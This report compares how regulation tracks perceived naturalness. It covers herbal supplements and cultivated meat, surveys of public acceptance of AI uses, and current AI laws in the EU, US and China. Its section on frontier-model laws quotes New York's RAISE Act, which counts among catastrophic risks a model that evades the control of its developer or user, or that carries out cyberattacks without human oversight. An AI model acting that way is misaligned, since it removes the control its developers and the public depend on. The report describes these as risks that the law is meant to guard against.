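| What must the company do before selling it? | Prove that it is safe | Notify the FDA 75 days ahead, usually only if nobody sold the ingredient before 15 October 1994 |
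| What must the FDA prove to remove it? | That safety is no longer established | That it poses a "significant or unreasonable risk" |

The additive rules have a large exception for ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, and companies have long been able to decide for themselves whether an ingredient qualifies. So the gap is narrower in practice than it looks in the table.

The FDA's treatment of stevia, a sweet-tasting plant, depended on the product category. From 1995 the agency let companies import stevia leaf for use in supplements but still objected to it as a sweetener in ordinary food, even though the plant's naturalness and hazard were the same in both uses.

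The 1994 law does not refer to nature as the EU's definition of a GMO does. It covers vitamins, minerals and amino acids as well as herbs, and factories make many of these synthetically. Its exemption for ingredients already on sale resembles the EU's exemption for older methods of mutagenesis, since both favour what is familiar.

### Injuries from supplements

Andrew Geller of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and his colleagues published the best-known estimate of harm in 2015. Using ten years of records from 63 hospitals, they estimated that supplements cause about 23,000 emergency visits a year in the United States, of which about 2,150 lead to a hospital stay. Weight-loss and energy products caused many of these visits, often for a racing heart or chest pain. The total also includes some visits unrelated to herbs, by older people who had choked on vitamin pills.

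About half of American adults take supplements. If that is roughly 150 million people, the estimate works out to one or two emergency visits a year for every 10,000 users. Medicines cause more than 20 times as many visits in total. The true figure for supplements may be higher because patients often do not tell doctors they take them.

Liver injury is rarer but more serious. Between 2004 and 2013, a network of American hospitals traced liver injuries in 839 patients to drugs or supplements. Victor Navarro and colleagues found that supplements caused 130 of these injuries, and that their share rose from 7% to 20% over the period. Among patients harmed by supplements other than bodybuilding products, 13% died or needed a transplant, compared with 3% of those harmed by conventional medicines. These were specialist hospitals, so the figures do not measure how often supplements damage the liver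 in the wider population.

Some products sold as herbal contain drugs that are not listed on the label. Between 2007 and 2016 the FDA identified 776 supplements with undeclared drugs, such as the active ingredient of Viagra. Buyers who trusted these supplements because they seemed natural were taking synthetic medicine.

The most serious case was ephedra, a plant that contains the stimulant ephedrine. American companies sold it for weight loss and energy. In 1997 the FDA proposed limiting the dose, but it withdrew most of the proposal in 2000 after critics questioned the agency's evidence. In 2003 the research institute RAND reviewed clinical trials and found that ephedra and ephedrine raised the odds of heart palpitations, psychiatric symptoms and stomach problems by two to three and a half times. The baseball player Steve Bechler died the same year after taking an ephedra product.

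The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, the first time it had used the 1994 law to ban an ingredient. A manufacturer challenged the ban and won at first because the court found that the FDA had not proved low doses were dangerous. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2006.

The FDA took seven years to go from its first proposal on ephedra to a ban, despite reports of deaths. Texas banned the sale of cultivated salmon about three months after the FDA cleared it. The comparison is a little unfair, because a legislature can act faster than an agency and some states banned ephedra before the FDA did. But Texas did not have to prove that the salmon was harmful, as the FDA did with ephedra.

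### European rules on herbal medicines

The EU requires more evidence to approve a herb for sale as a medicine. Under a 2004 directive, a company must register a traditional herbal medicine with a national authority. It must show that people have used the product as a medicine for at least 30 years, including 15 in the EU, and supply a review of the safety data. It must also meet the same manufacturing standards as for other medicines. It does not need clinical trials, because long use can make the product's effects plausible.

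Many companies avoid this procedure by selling herbs as food supplements. They cannot then claim that the herbs treat a disease, and most countries require them only to notify the authorities. The EU can still ban dangerous ingredients, as it did with ephedra in food and supplements in 2015. European law is therefore stricter than American law on herbal medicines, but only slightly stricter on herbal supplements.

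### Did industry get the laws it wanted?

Industry's influence is easiest to see in the 1994 law. Health food shops and manufacturers campaigned against the FDA, and in 1993 some shops covered their supplement shelves in black cloth to show customers what they might lose. Senator Orrin Hatch, one of the law's main sponsors, represented Utah, where many supplement companies are based. The law describes the industry as an integral part of the economy, with sales of at least $4 billion a year.

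Public opinion did not clearly demand such a loose law. In polls that Robert Blendon of Harvard and colleagues published in 2001, about four in five Americans wanted the FDA to review the safety of new supplements before sale. The campaign had also focused more on people's freedom to take vitamins than on the naturalness of herbs. The perceived naturalness of supplements may have made voters less worried, but the industry's influence better explains what Congress did.

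Industry interests explain the meat bans less well, at least in the United States. In Nebraska, Governor Jim Pillen, one of the country's largest pork producers, pushed for the ban, but ranchers and farming groups were among its strongest opponents, saying they could compete without the government's help (Fortune, 2025). The South Dakota Cattlemen's Association testified against a permanent ban, though the state's livestock industry welcomed the temporary one (Green Queen's *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat*). Two of the largest American meat companies, Tyson and Cargill, had invested in Upside.

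Cultivated meat has not yet threatened ranchers' incomes. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) attributes a collapse in investment to high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and the difficulty of producing at scale. Ranchers might still want to stop a competitor while it is weak. Industry interests are a much stronger explanation for strict regulation in Italy, where the main farmers' association campaigned openly against it.

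### Separating lobbying from perception

If lobbying by the livestock industry causes the bans, places without that industry should allow cultivated meat even if people there find it unnatural. Singapore fits this prediction, since it has very little livestock and was the first to approve cultivated meat. But it also imports more than 90% of its food, and its Ministry of Trade and Industry links work on novel foods to food security, so the government had a separate reason to approve it.

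Some places with large livestock industries have not banned cultivated meat, which is evidence that lobbying alone is not enough to cause a ban. Australia and New Zealand, both major meat exporters, approved a cultivated quail in 2025. Iowa, which raises more pigs than any other state, changed its labelling rules but did not impose a ban, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Texas Becomes Seventh State to Ban Cultivated Meat* (2025).

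Plant-based burgers compete with the same ranchers as cultivated meat and sell far more, but participants in the burger survey rated them more natural. Several states have restricted the use of words such as "meat" on their labels but have not banned the burgers. This suggests that the difference in treatment comes more from perceived naturalness than from lobbying. However, plant-based burgers were already in shops, so a ban would have angered customers and retailers, while almost nobody would notice the absence of cultivated meat.

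Votes by individual legislators could provide better evidence. A researcher could estimate:

support for a ban = a + b₁ × livestock + b₂ × donations + b₃ × unnaturalness + b₄ × party

Here livestock is the industry's share of jobs in the legislator's district, donations are contributions from livestock groups, and unnaturalness is how artificial the district's voters think cultivated meat is. If lobbying drives the votes, b₁ and b₂ should be large, and if perception drives them, b₃ should be large. The effects would be hard to separate because rural districts tend to have more ranches, vote Republican and perhaps also value traditional food more. Republican legislators from cities with no ranches would be the most useful cases.

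All eight states that ban cultivated meat voted for Donald Trump in 2024, so party helps explain the bans. Protein Production Technology reports that the link between naturalness and support held across political parties, at least for climate technologies. If voters in both parties dislike unnatural things, perception alone would have led some Democratic states to ban cultivated meat too. Political culture, in which beef stands for a way of life, probably turned a shared dislike into law in some states and not in others.

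### Scores

| Measure | Cultivated meat | Herbal supplements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived unnaturalness | High | Low |
| Evidence of hazard | Low, with a very short record | Medium |
| US stringency | 3 federally for meat and poultry, 1 for fish; 4 in states with bans | 2 for most; 4 for ephedra |
| Stringency elsewhere | 3 in Singapore and the EU; 4 in Italy | In the EU, 3 as medicines and usually 2 as food supplements |

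Supplements have a low score for unnaturalness, inferred from how sellers advertise them and from research on natural remedies. This score may not hold for bodybuilding or energy products. Supplements score 2 for regulation in the United States because of rules on notification, labelling and injury reporting, though many herbs on sale before 1994 need no notification.

Of the comparisons so far, this one best fits the hypothesis that products seen as unnatural are regulated more strictly. Cultivated meat faces stricter laws than herbal supplements, even though there is more evidence that supplements cause harm. This is weaker support than it seems, because industry interests explain the supplement law at least as well, and most American states have not banned cultivated meat.

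## Which uses of AI people find unnatural

People find some uses of AI more unnatural than others, even though all of them are artificial. Many of these uses run on similar software, so they are easier to compare than herbal supplements and cultivated meat, which differ in their makers, customers and history as well as in how natural they seem.

### A survey of 100 uses

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 US adults about 100 uses of AI. Half were personal, such as letting AI manage one's finances, and half were organisational, such as letting AI run electricity and water systems. Each participant rated 12 randomly chosen uses, either all personal or all organisational, so about 70 people rated each use.

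For each use, participants ticked any of five statements that applied: it is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, it reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The researchers had started with 12 qualities and kept the five that best predicted acceptability in a pilot survey of 120 people.

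The table shows nine of the uses. The last column converts the share of people who ticked "unnatural" into a low, medium or high score, the scale used for the other technologies, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds.

| Use of AI | Unnatural | Risky | Acceptability | Unnaturalness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic relationship with a robot | 97% | 42% | 1.89 | High |
| AI version of oneself that talks to others after one's death | 92% | 30% | 2.42 | High |
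| Robot that cares for children | 78% | 86% | 1.89 | High |
| Decisions about launching nuclear weapons | 62% | 94% | 1.31 | Medium |
| Criminal sentences without human review | 50% | 91% | 1.85 | Medium |
| Running electricity and water systems | 29% | 81% | 3.51 | Low |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 28% | 94% | 3.43 | Low |
| Managing personal finances | 7% | 79% | 4.25 | Low |
| Ordering groceries | 6% | 16% | 5.74 | Low |

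The uses that most people called unnatural mainly involve love, birth, death, faith or the body. This pattern is close to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' idea of natural purpose.

The purpose of a use also affects how unnatural it seems. Physically merging with AI seemed unnatural to 44% of participants when it restored abilities lost to injury or illness, 64% when it improved a person's thinking, and 87% when it made a pet more intelligent. The share who saw a benefit was 63%, 28% and 10%, respectively. Across all 100 uses, the correlation between perceived unnaturalness and perceived benefit was −0.62, so participants may partly have used "unnatural" to mean "pointless".

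Perceived unnaturalness and perceived risk were only weakly correlated (0.18), so either one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. In the burger survey, the least natural product also seemed the riskiest, but with AI the two judgments often differed. As many participants called driverless cars risky as called AI control of nuclear weapons risky, but fewer than half as many called the cars unnatural.

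People find a use of AI less acceptable if it seems unnatural or risky. Participants gave the same average acceptability rating, 4.25, to relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis and to letting it manage one's finances. Emotional support seemed unnatural to 58% and risky to 37%, while managing finances seemed unnatural to 7% and risky to 79%.

### Predicting what people will accept

Eriksson and colleagues used linear regression to predict the average acceptability of each use from the shares of participants who ticked each box. To avoid testing the equation on the data that produced it, they fitted it to 99 uses, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every use. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in acceptability. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. The difference of about 22 points comes from dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together,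 so it does not show how much unnaturalness adds on its own.

Philipp Brauner and colleagues had earlier found that risk and benefit alone explained most of the variation in how Germans valued 71 AI scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the German scenarios mostly described what AI might be able to do, while their own scenarios described what people choose to do with it.

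They also fitted a separate equation to 40 organisational uses:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality is a share between 0 and 1. For AI that runs electricity and water systems, 81% of participants ticked risk, 39% benefit, 3% dishonesty, 29% unnaturalness and 49% reduced accountability. The equation gives:

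5.92 − 1.33 + 0.41 − 0.07 − 0.76 − 0.49 ≈ 3.7

The actual average was 3.51. If 62% of participants had called this use unnatural, as they did for nuclear launch decisions, predicted acceptability would be lower by 2.62 × (0.62 − 0.29), or about 0.86 points. Even if every participant had ticked "risky", it would be lower by only about 0.3 points.

For nuclear launch decisions, the equation predicts 1.34, and the actual average was 1.31. The two predictions differ by 2.35 points. Unnaturalness accounts for 0.86 of that difference, dishonesty for 0.79 and risk for only 0.21.

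The results probably understate how much risk matters to people's views on nuclear weapons, because participants could only tick "risky" or leave it blank. The data show how many people saw a risk but not how large they thought it was, so a power cut and a nuclear war can get similar scores. Participants who thought nuclear launch decisions were far worse could express this only by ticking more boxes, which may be why 38% called them dishonest. Some of the apparent effect of unnaturalness is therefore probably due to the severity of the possible harm.

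This problem is smaller for personal uses, which have their own equation. Its largest coefficient is for benefit (2.72), followed by unnaturalness (−1.59), dishonesty (−1.16) and risk (−1.04). Predicted acceptability is 2.2 points lower for a robot romance than for AI that manages one's finances. Unnaturalness accounts for 1.4 points of this gap and lower benefit for 0.9, while the robot romance's lower perceived risk narrows it. Few people would think a robot romance could do more damage than losing their savings, so severity is an unlikely explanation here.

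### How far to trust the equation

The study shows correlations, so it cannot establish that finding a use unnatural makes people reject it. People who already reject a use may tick every negative box to be consistent. Participants ticked the boxes just before they rated acceptability, which could have encouraged this.

Eriksson and colleagues compared participants who found a use of AI acceptable with those who found it unacceptable. The two groups tended to agree on which uses were unnatural (a correlation of 0.55) and which were risky (0.69), but agreed much less on which were beneficial (0.20).

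For the second, stricter check, the researchers averaged the share of supporters and the share of opponents who ticked each box for a use, so its unnaturalness score no longer depended on how many people opposed it. With these scores, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half the original figure and slightly below the 50% target the researchers had set in advance for their main test.

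The real figure is probably between 46.6% and 91.4%. The higher figure is likely too high because it partly reflects people's wish to be consistent. The lower one may be too low because it depends on very small groups for the most one-sided uses. Only a few of the roughly 70 people who rated AI control of nuclear weapons can have found it acceptable, and the strict check gives their answers the same weight as everyone else's.

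The percentages also describe average ratings, which are much easier to predict than individual ones. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. All participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may weigh the qualities differently.

### Experience and familiarity

People with experience of a particular use of AI found it more acceptable and were less likely to call it unnatural, risky or dishonest. The typical correlation between experience and acceptability was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. Eriksson and colleagues estimated that the five qualities account for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptability.

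Experience may make AI seem more natural, but people who never minded a use are also more likely to try it. Organisational uses help a little to separate these explanations, because people often cannot choose whether a company's customer service uses AI. The link between experience and perceived naturalness was weaker for these uses but still present, as one would expect if personal choice explained some of it.

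If familiarity does make a use seem more natural, perceived unnaturalness should affect laws most when lawmakers write them early. Unnaturalness would also be hard to separate from novelty, as it was with gene-edited plants. But novelty cannot be the whole explanation. Participants had almost no experience of either robot romance (an average of 1.05 on a five-point scale) or driverless cars (1.34), but 97% called robot romance unnatural, compared with 28% for driverless cars.

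### Moral opposition to AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examined whether people's preferences about AI have turned into matters of right and wrong, a process called moralization. Her co-author Yoel Inbar also worked on the surveys that found absolute moral opposition to GM food.

The study first measured moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found about as much of it in headlines about AI as in those about GMOs and vaccines. According to a summary reproduced in the Marginal Revolution post *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, the study covered 69,890 headlines, AI ranked above both GMOs and vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. This is only weak evidence about public opinion, because journalists write the headlines, and one about criminals who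 use AI for fraud can contain moral language even if nobody thinks AI itself is wrong.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Opponents were a minority, between 6% and 44%. Most of them showed three signs of moral opposition:

- They said their view would stay the same whatever the consequences.
- They thought a small amount of the practice was as wrong as a large amount.
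- They thought it was wrong everywhere, not just in their own society.

An earlier version of the study found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but did not find this for the fourth use it covered. Michael Inzlicht, the psychologist who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, stresses in his introduction to her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralize AI are a minority.

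People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to the others as well. A statistical model with a single underlying factor fitted the answers best, and the researchers interpret that factor as a general moral feeling about AI. In the survey of 100 uses, acceptability varied enormously from one use to another. Both findings can be true because one person can be more hostile to AI than another while both agree that a robot romance is worse than automated grocery orders. General hostility could increase the pressure to regulate AI as a whole, but differences between uses are more relevant to why some face stricter laws than others.

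Moral views also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back after either 75 or 573 days for a grading task in which they could use AI. Participants whose moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less, even though it would have benefited them. This is good evidence that the surveys measured a lasting attitude. It doesn't show that these people want AI banned, because people can refuse to use a tool without wanting to stop others from using it.

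People can oppose AI on moral grounds without finding it unnatural. Some object to AI art, for instance, because they think it exploits artists. People who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for their opposition. The researchers take this as a sign that the moral feeling comes first and the reasons later. But these opponents may sincerely believe that AI does harm, as Gray and Schein argued about opponents of GM food.

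### Jobs that people want humans to do

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School divide objections to AI in the workplace into those about performance, which should fade as AI improves, and those of principle, which should not. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Participants rated each occupation twice, first for the AI available at the time and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. They also completed a questionnaire on moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever its benefits.

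The public supported automating 30% of occupations with existing AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI, so for most occupations, resistance seems to depend on how well AI performs. But about 12% of occupations remained off-limits because participants found automating them morally repugnant.

People were also hesitant about many jobs outside this group. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the study, mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports doctors and bakers. It lists funeral directors, athletes and artists among the jobs that people had strong moral objections to automating. Moral repugnance therefore does not simply follow hazard, since a reactor operator's mistake could do far more damage than a funeral director's.

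*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives scores for the occupations at each end of the repugnance scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Some can be matched roughly with uses from the survey of 100:

| Occupation | Repugnance of automating it | Closest use in the survey of 100 | Unnatural | Risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clergy | 5.91 | Relying on AI for spiritual guidance | 73% | 33% |
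| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Robot that cares for children | 78% | 86% |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | AI psychologist as main source of support | 42% | 81% |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | AI judge in small claims | 50% | 68% |
| File clerks | 2.17 | Data entry and other tedious work | 9% | 23% |

Unnaturalness matches repugnance fairly well in these rows, except for therapists, where many more people found the closest matching use risky than unnatural. Risk fits less well, mainly because clergy had the highest repugnance score, but few participants saw much danger in spiritual guidance from AI. This is only suggestive, since five rough matches are too few to establish a pattern. Friis and Riley's scale measures concerns about dignity and betrayal and does not directly measure unnaturalness.

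People may also object to losing a human worker more than to the use of AI. Friis and Riley found moral resistance when they asked about automating the job of fraud examiner. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked about AI as a tool for detecting financial fraud, participants rated its acceptability at 5.60, among the highest in the survey. According to the article, 94% of Friis and Riley's participants supported using existing AI to help people do their work.

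Concern for workers, rather than a preference for the natural, could therefore explain some of the resistance. The occupations that people wanted to protect tend to pay higher wages and employ more white and female workers than other occupations. Riley also warns that automation is easy to accept as a hypothetical, and that people may feel less comfortable once it happens. The survey did not ask participants about automating their own jobs.

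### Does seeing more harm lead to support for stricter rules?

People who think an AI system is dangerous might be expected to want stricter rules. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues tested this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), using a fictional AI assistant called Corion. They ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults, and three of these varied Corion's autonomy. Some participants read that it could turn itself on, set its own goals and act independently, while others read that it could not. All then rated how harmful AI in general is and how much they supported bans on advanced AI, such as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans.

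In all three experiments, participants who read about the autonomous Corion thought AI was more harmful, but the effect was small, between about 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. Their support for bans did not measurably change in any of them.

This does not show that perceived harm has no effect on policy views. In every experiment, people who thought AI more harmful also supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If perceived harm causes support for bans, the expected effect of autonomy is roughly:

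effect on support for bans = effect on perceived harm × correlation between the two

In the first experiment this gives 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers found an effect of 0.12, which is close to the prediction but too small to detect reliably with 254 participants. The largest experiment had 1,451 participants, but autonomy affected perceived harm so little there that the formula predicts an effect of only 0.06. The experiments were therefore too small to settle the question. The ban questions also had little to do with Corion, since someone who worries about an office assistant that sets its own goals may have no view on AI-enhanced humans.

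Larger surveys do find that people who see AI as a high risk support regulating it more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found this among 14,239 people surveyed in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They also asked participants to choose one proposal from each of several pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, and this preference was about the same for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

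If people want safety to come first to the same extent in offices and in war, their general preferences cannot explain why lawmakers regulate AI differently in the two. But the survey compared only three broad areas, far fewer than Eriksson and colleagues' 100 specific uses, and did not ask how unnatural AI seemed in any of them. A more direct test would be to ask people how strictly the law should treat each of the 100 uses, then check whether unnaturalness predicts their answers once risk is taken into account.

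Support for restricting AI may depend on trust as well as perceived harm. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. People who saw AI as riskier, and people who trusted the government more, were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions.

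This complicates the idea that distrust led to Europe's strict rules on GM crops. Americans who trust their government seem more willing to let it regulate AI, perhaps because they expect it to regulate well. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship across their seven countries between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. The two surveys used different questions and were conducted two years apart, so the role of trust remains unclear.

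## Which uses of AI have been regulated

Lawmakers have regulated both some uses of AI that many people find unnatural, such as artificial companions, and some that few people do, such as driverless cars. The EU, China and many American states now have binding rules on AI. These rules target four things: imitation of people and intimacy, decisions about people, the most capable models, and automation of infrastructure, finance and business.

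The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws and covers all four groups. It came into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Apart from the rules on those models, the rules depend mostly on what the AI is used for. The same software might have no duties when it sorts holiday photos but many when it sorts job applications.

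| Group | Law | Applies from | Main duties | Highest penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation and intimacy | California SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclose that a companion chatbot is AI, respond to suicidal users, protect minors | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | 2 |
| | China's measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Assess safety, limit dependence, protect minors and older people | Liability for providers | 3, with the general filing rules |
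| | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025; platforms from May 2026 | Do not publish sexual deepfakes; remove them within 48 hours | Two years in prison, three if the victim is a minor | 4 |
| | EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | December 2026 | Do not sell or use them | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 4 |
| Decisions about people | New York City's hiring law | July 2023 | Audit hiring software for bias every year, notify applicants | $1,500 per violation | 2 |
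| | China's rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File algorithms, avoid unfair price differences | 100,000 yuan | 2 |
| | EU high-risk rules on hiring, credit and policing | December 2027 | Manage risks, provide human oversight, register | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 |
| Most capable models | California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | 2 |
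| | New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with faster reporting | $1 million, then $3 million | 2 |
| | EU rules on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks, notify the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 |
| Automation | California's driverless car permits | 2018 | Get a permit first | Loss of the permit | 3 |
| | EU high-risk rules on infrastructure | December 2027 | As for hiring | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 |

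Laws that score 2 can impose very different burdens. SB 243 mostly requires notices and a safety protocol, while a company that sells hiring software in the EU will have to test, document and register it. But most companies will certify their own systems, without an official's approval, so both laws score 2.

### Companions, deepfakes and therapists

Two teenagers' deaths did much to prompt the American chatbot laws. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Both had talked at length with chatbots on Character.AI. Setzer's mother sued in October 2024 and Peralta's family in September 2025. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle both cases in January 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). No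 court therefore ruled on whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

Legislators introduced California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) about three months after the first lawsuit. Setzer's mother campaigned for it, and the governor approved it that October. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and must direct suicidal users to crisis helplines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. For minors, they must also block sexual content and give regular reminders to take a break. Users have a right to sue, and from July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the California Assembly's analysis of *SB 1119*.

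Legislators in other states introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, by Student Privacy Compass's count, and twelve states enacted laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. All twelve require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 more laws to protect children from technology. One aim was to limit chatbot sessions (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) traces some of the laws to "horror stories" that would have seemed like fiction a decade ago.

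Stricter bills have often failed. Public Citizen's tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists two that governors vetoed, one in California in 2025 and one in Arizona in 2026. A bipartisan US Senate bill from October 2025 would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, but ABA Journal reported that it had yet to reach the floor.

China's measures on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication in a continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers that do not comply are liable (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). China's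 ethics rules of March 2026 also require expert review of some AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health (Latham & Watkins).

The score of 3 for China comes from older rules. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the authorities and assess their safety (解, 任 and 周, 2026, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). In practice, companies wait for the regulator to clear a public chatbot before they launch it. This also applies to chatbots that do not imitate a companion, so the strictness comes more from the government's concern about public opinion than from unnaturalness.

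Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of a real person naked or having sex. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a US federal crime to publish them, or real intimate images, without consent. One of its best-known supporters, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her.

The EU's ban on AI nudification tools began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Commission had not proposed it in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EU governments added it in March 2026, a few months after people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress women in photographs. The European Parliament wanted a similar ban. Violating the ban carries the AI Act's highest penalties, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*.

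The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from selling AI systems that are made to produce certain intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. It therefore excludes a nude image of an adult who does not exist, although such an image is more artificial than an altered photograph. Harm to a real person explains this limit better than unnaturalness does. The ban on child sexual abuse material is wider and includes wholly synthetic images.

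Some states restrict other human roles for AI. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy on its own in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000, though licensed therapists may still use it for support tasks. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Illinois among several states with rules on mental health chatbots. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for AI. No AI with legal rights had harmed anyone, so past harm cannot explain these laws. Artificiality doesn't explain them well either, because Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and parts of the environment.

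### Decisions about people

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned using AI to rate people by their social behaviour if this leads to unjustified treatment, to predict crimes from a personality profile alone, or to read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The deepfake and child abuse bans raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

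The EU's high-risk rules cover most AI decisions about people, but lawmakers have delayed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected. The rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. The EU said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030.

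In the meantime, Europeans have some protection under the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. People can generally refuse a decision with serious effects if a machine alone made it, or demand that a human review it. Where the law permits such decisions, companies must tell people about them. These rules rate roughly a 2 on the scale, and the score will stay the same in 2027 even though the duties will become much heavier.

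The American rules are patchy. Illinois has regulated AI analysis of job interview videos since 2020. Colorado passed a broad law on important automated decisions in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. Alabama regulated the use of AI in health insurance decisions in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, a rule that scores 4, and several other cities followed.

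In China, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover unfair price differences and the software that assigns work to delivery riders. These rules came four years before the measures on human-like AI, so Chinese regulators did not start with the uses that seem most unnatural.

### The most capable models

California, New York and the EU have laws aimed at the most capable AI models, which developers call frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

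The Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting initial and later training together. Developers of these models must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

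- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

These large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and may not operate a frontier model in the state without one. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe, so the law scores 2 even though the requirement resembles a licence.

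The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, which brought them closer to SB 53's limit. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.01% of it to a $1 million fine. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of revenue, or $300 million for the same company.

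SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and the EU's stricter rules on general-purpose models start at a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. All three laws apply partly based on how much computing power the developer used, which makes them process-based, like the EU's rules on GM crops. Lawmakers use computing power because it is easy to measure and roughly tracks what a model can do.

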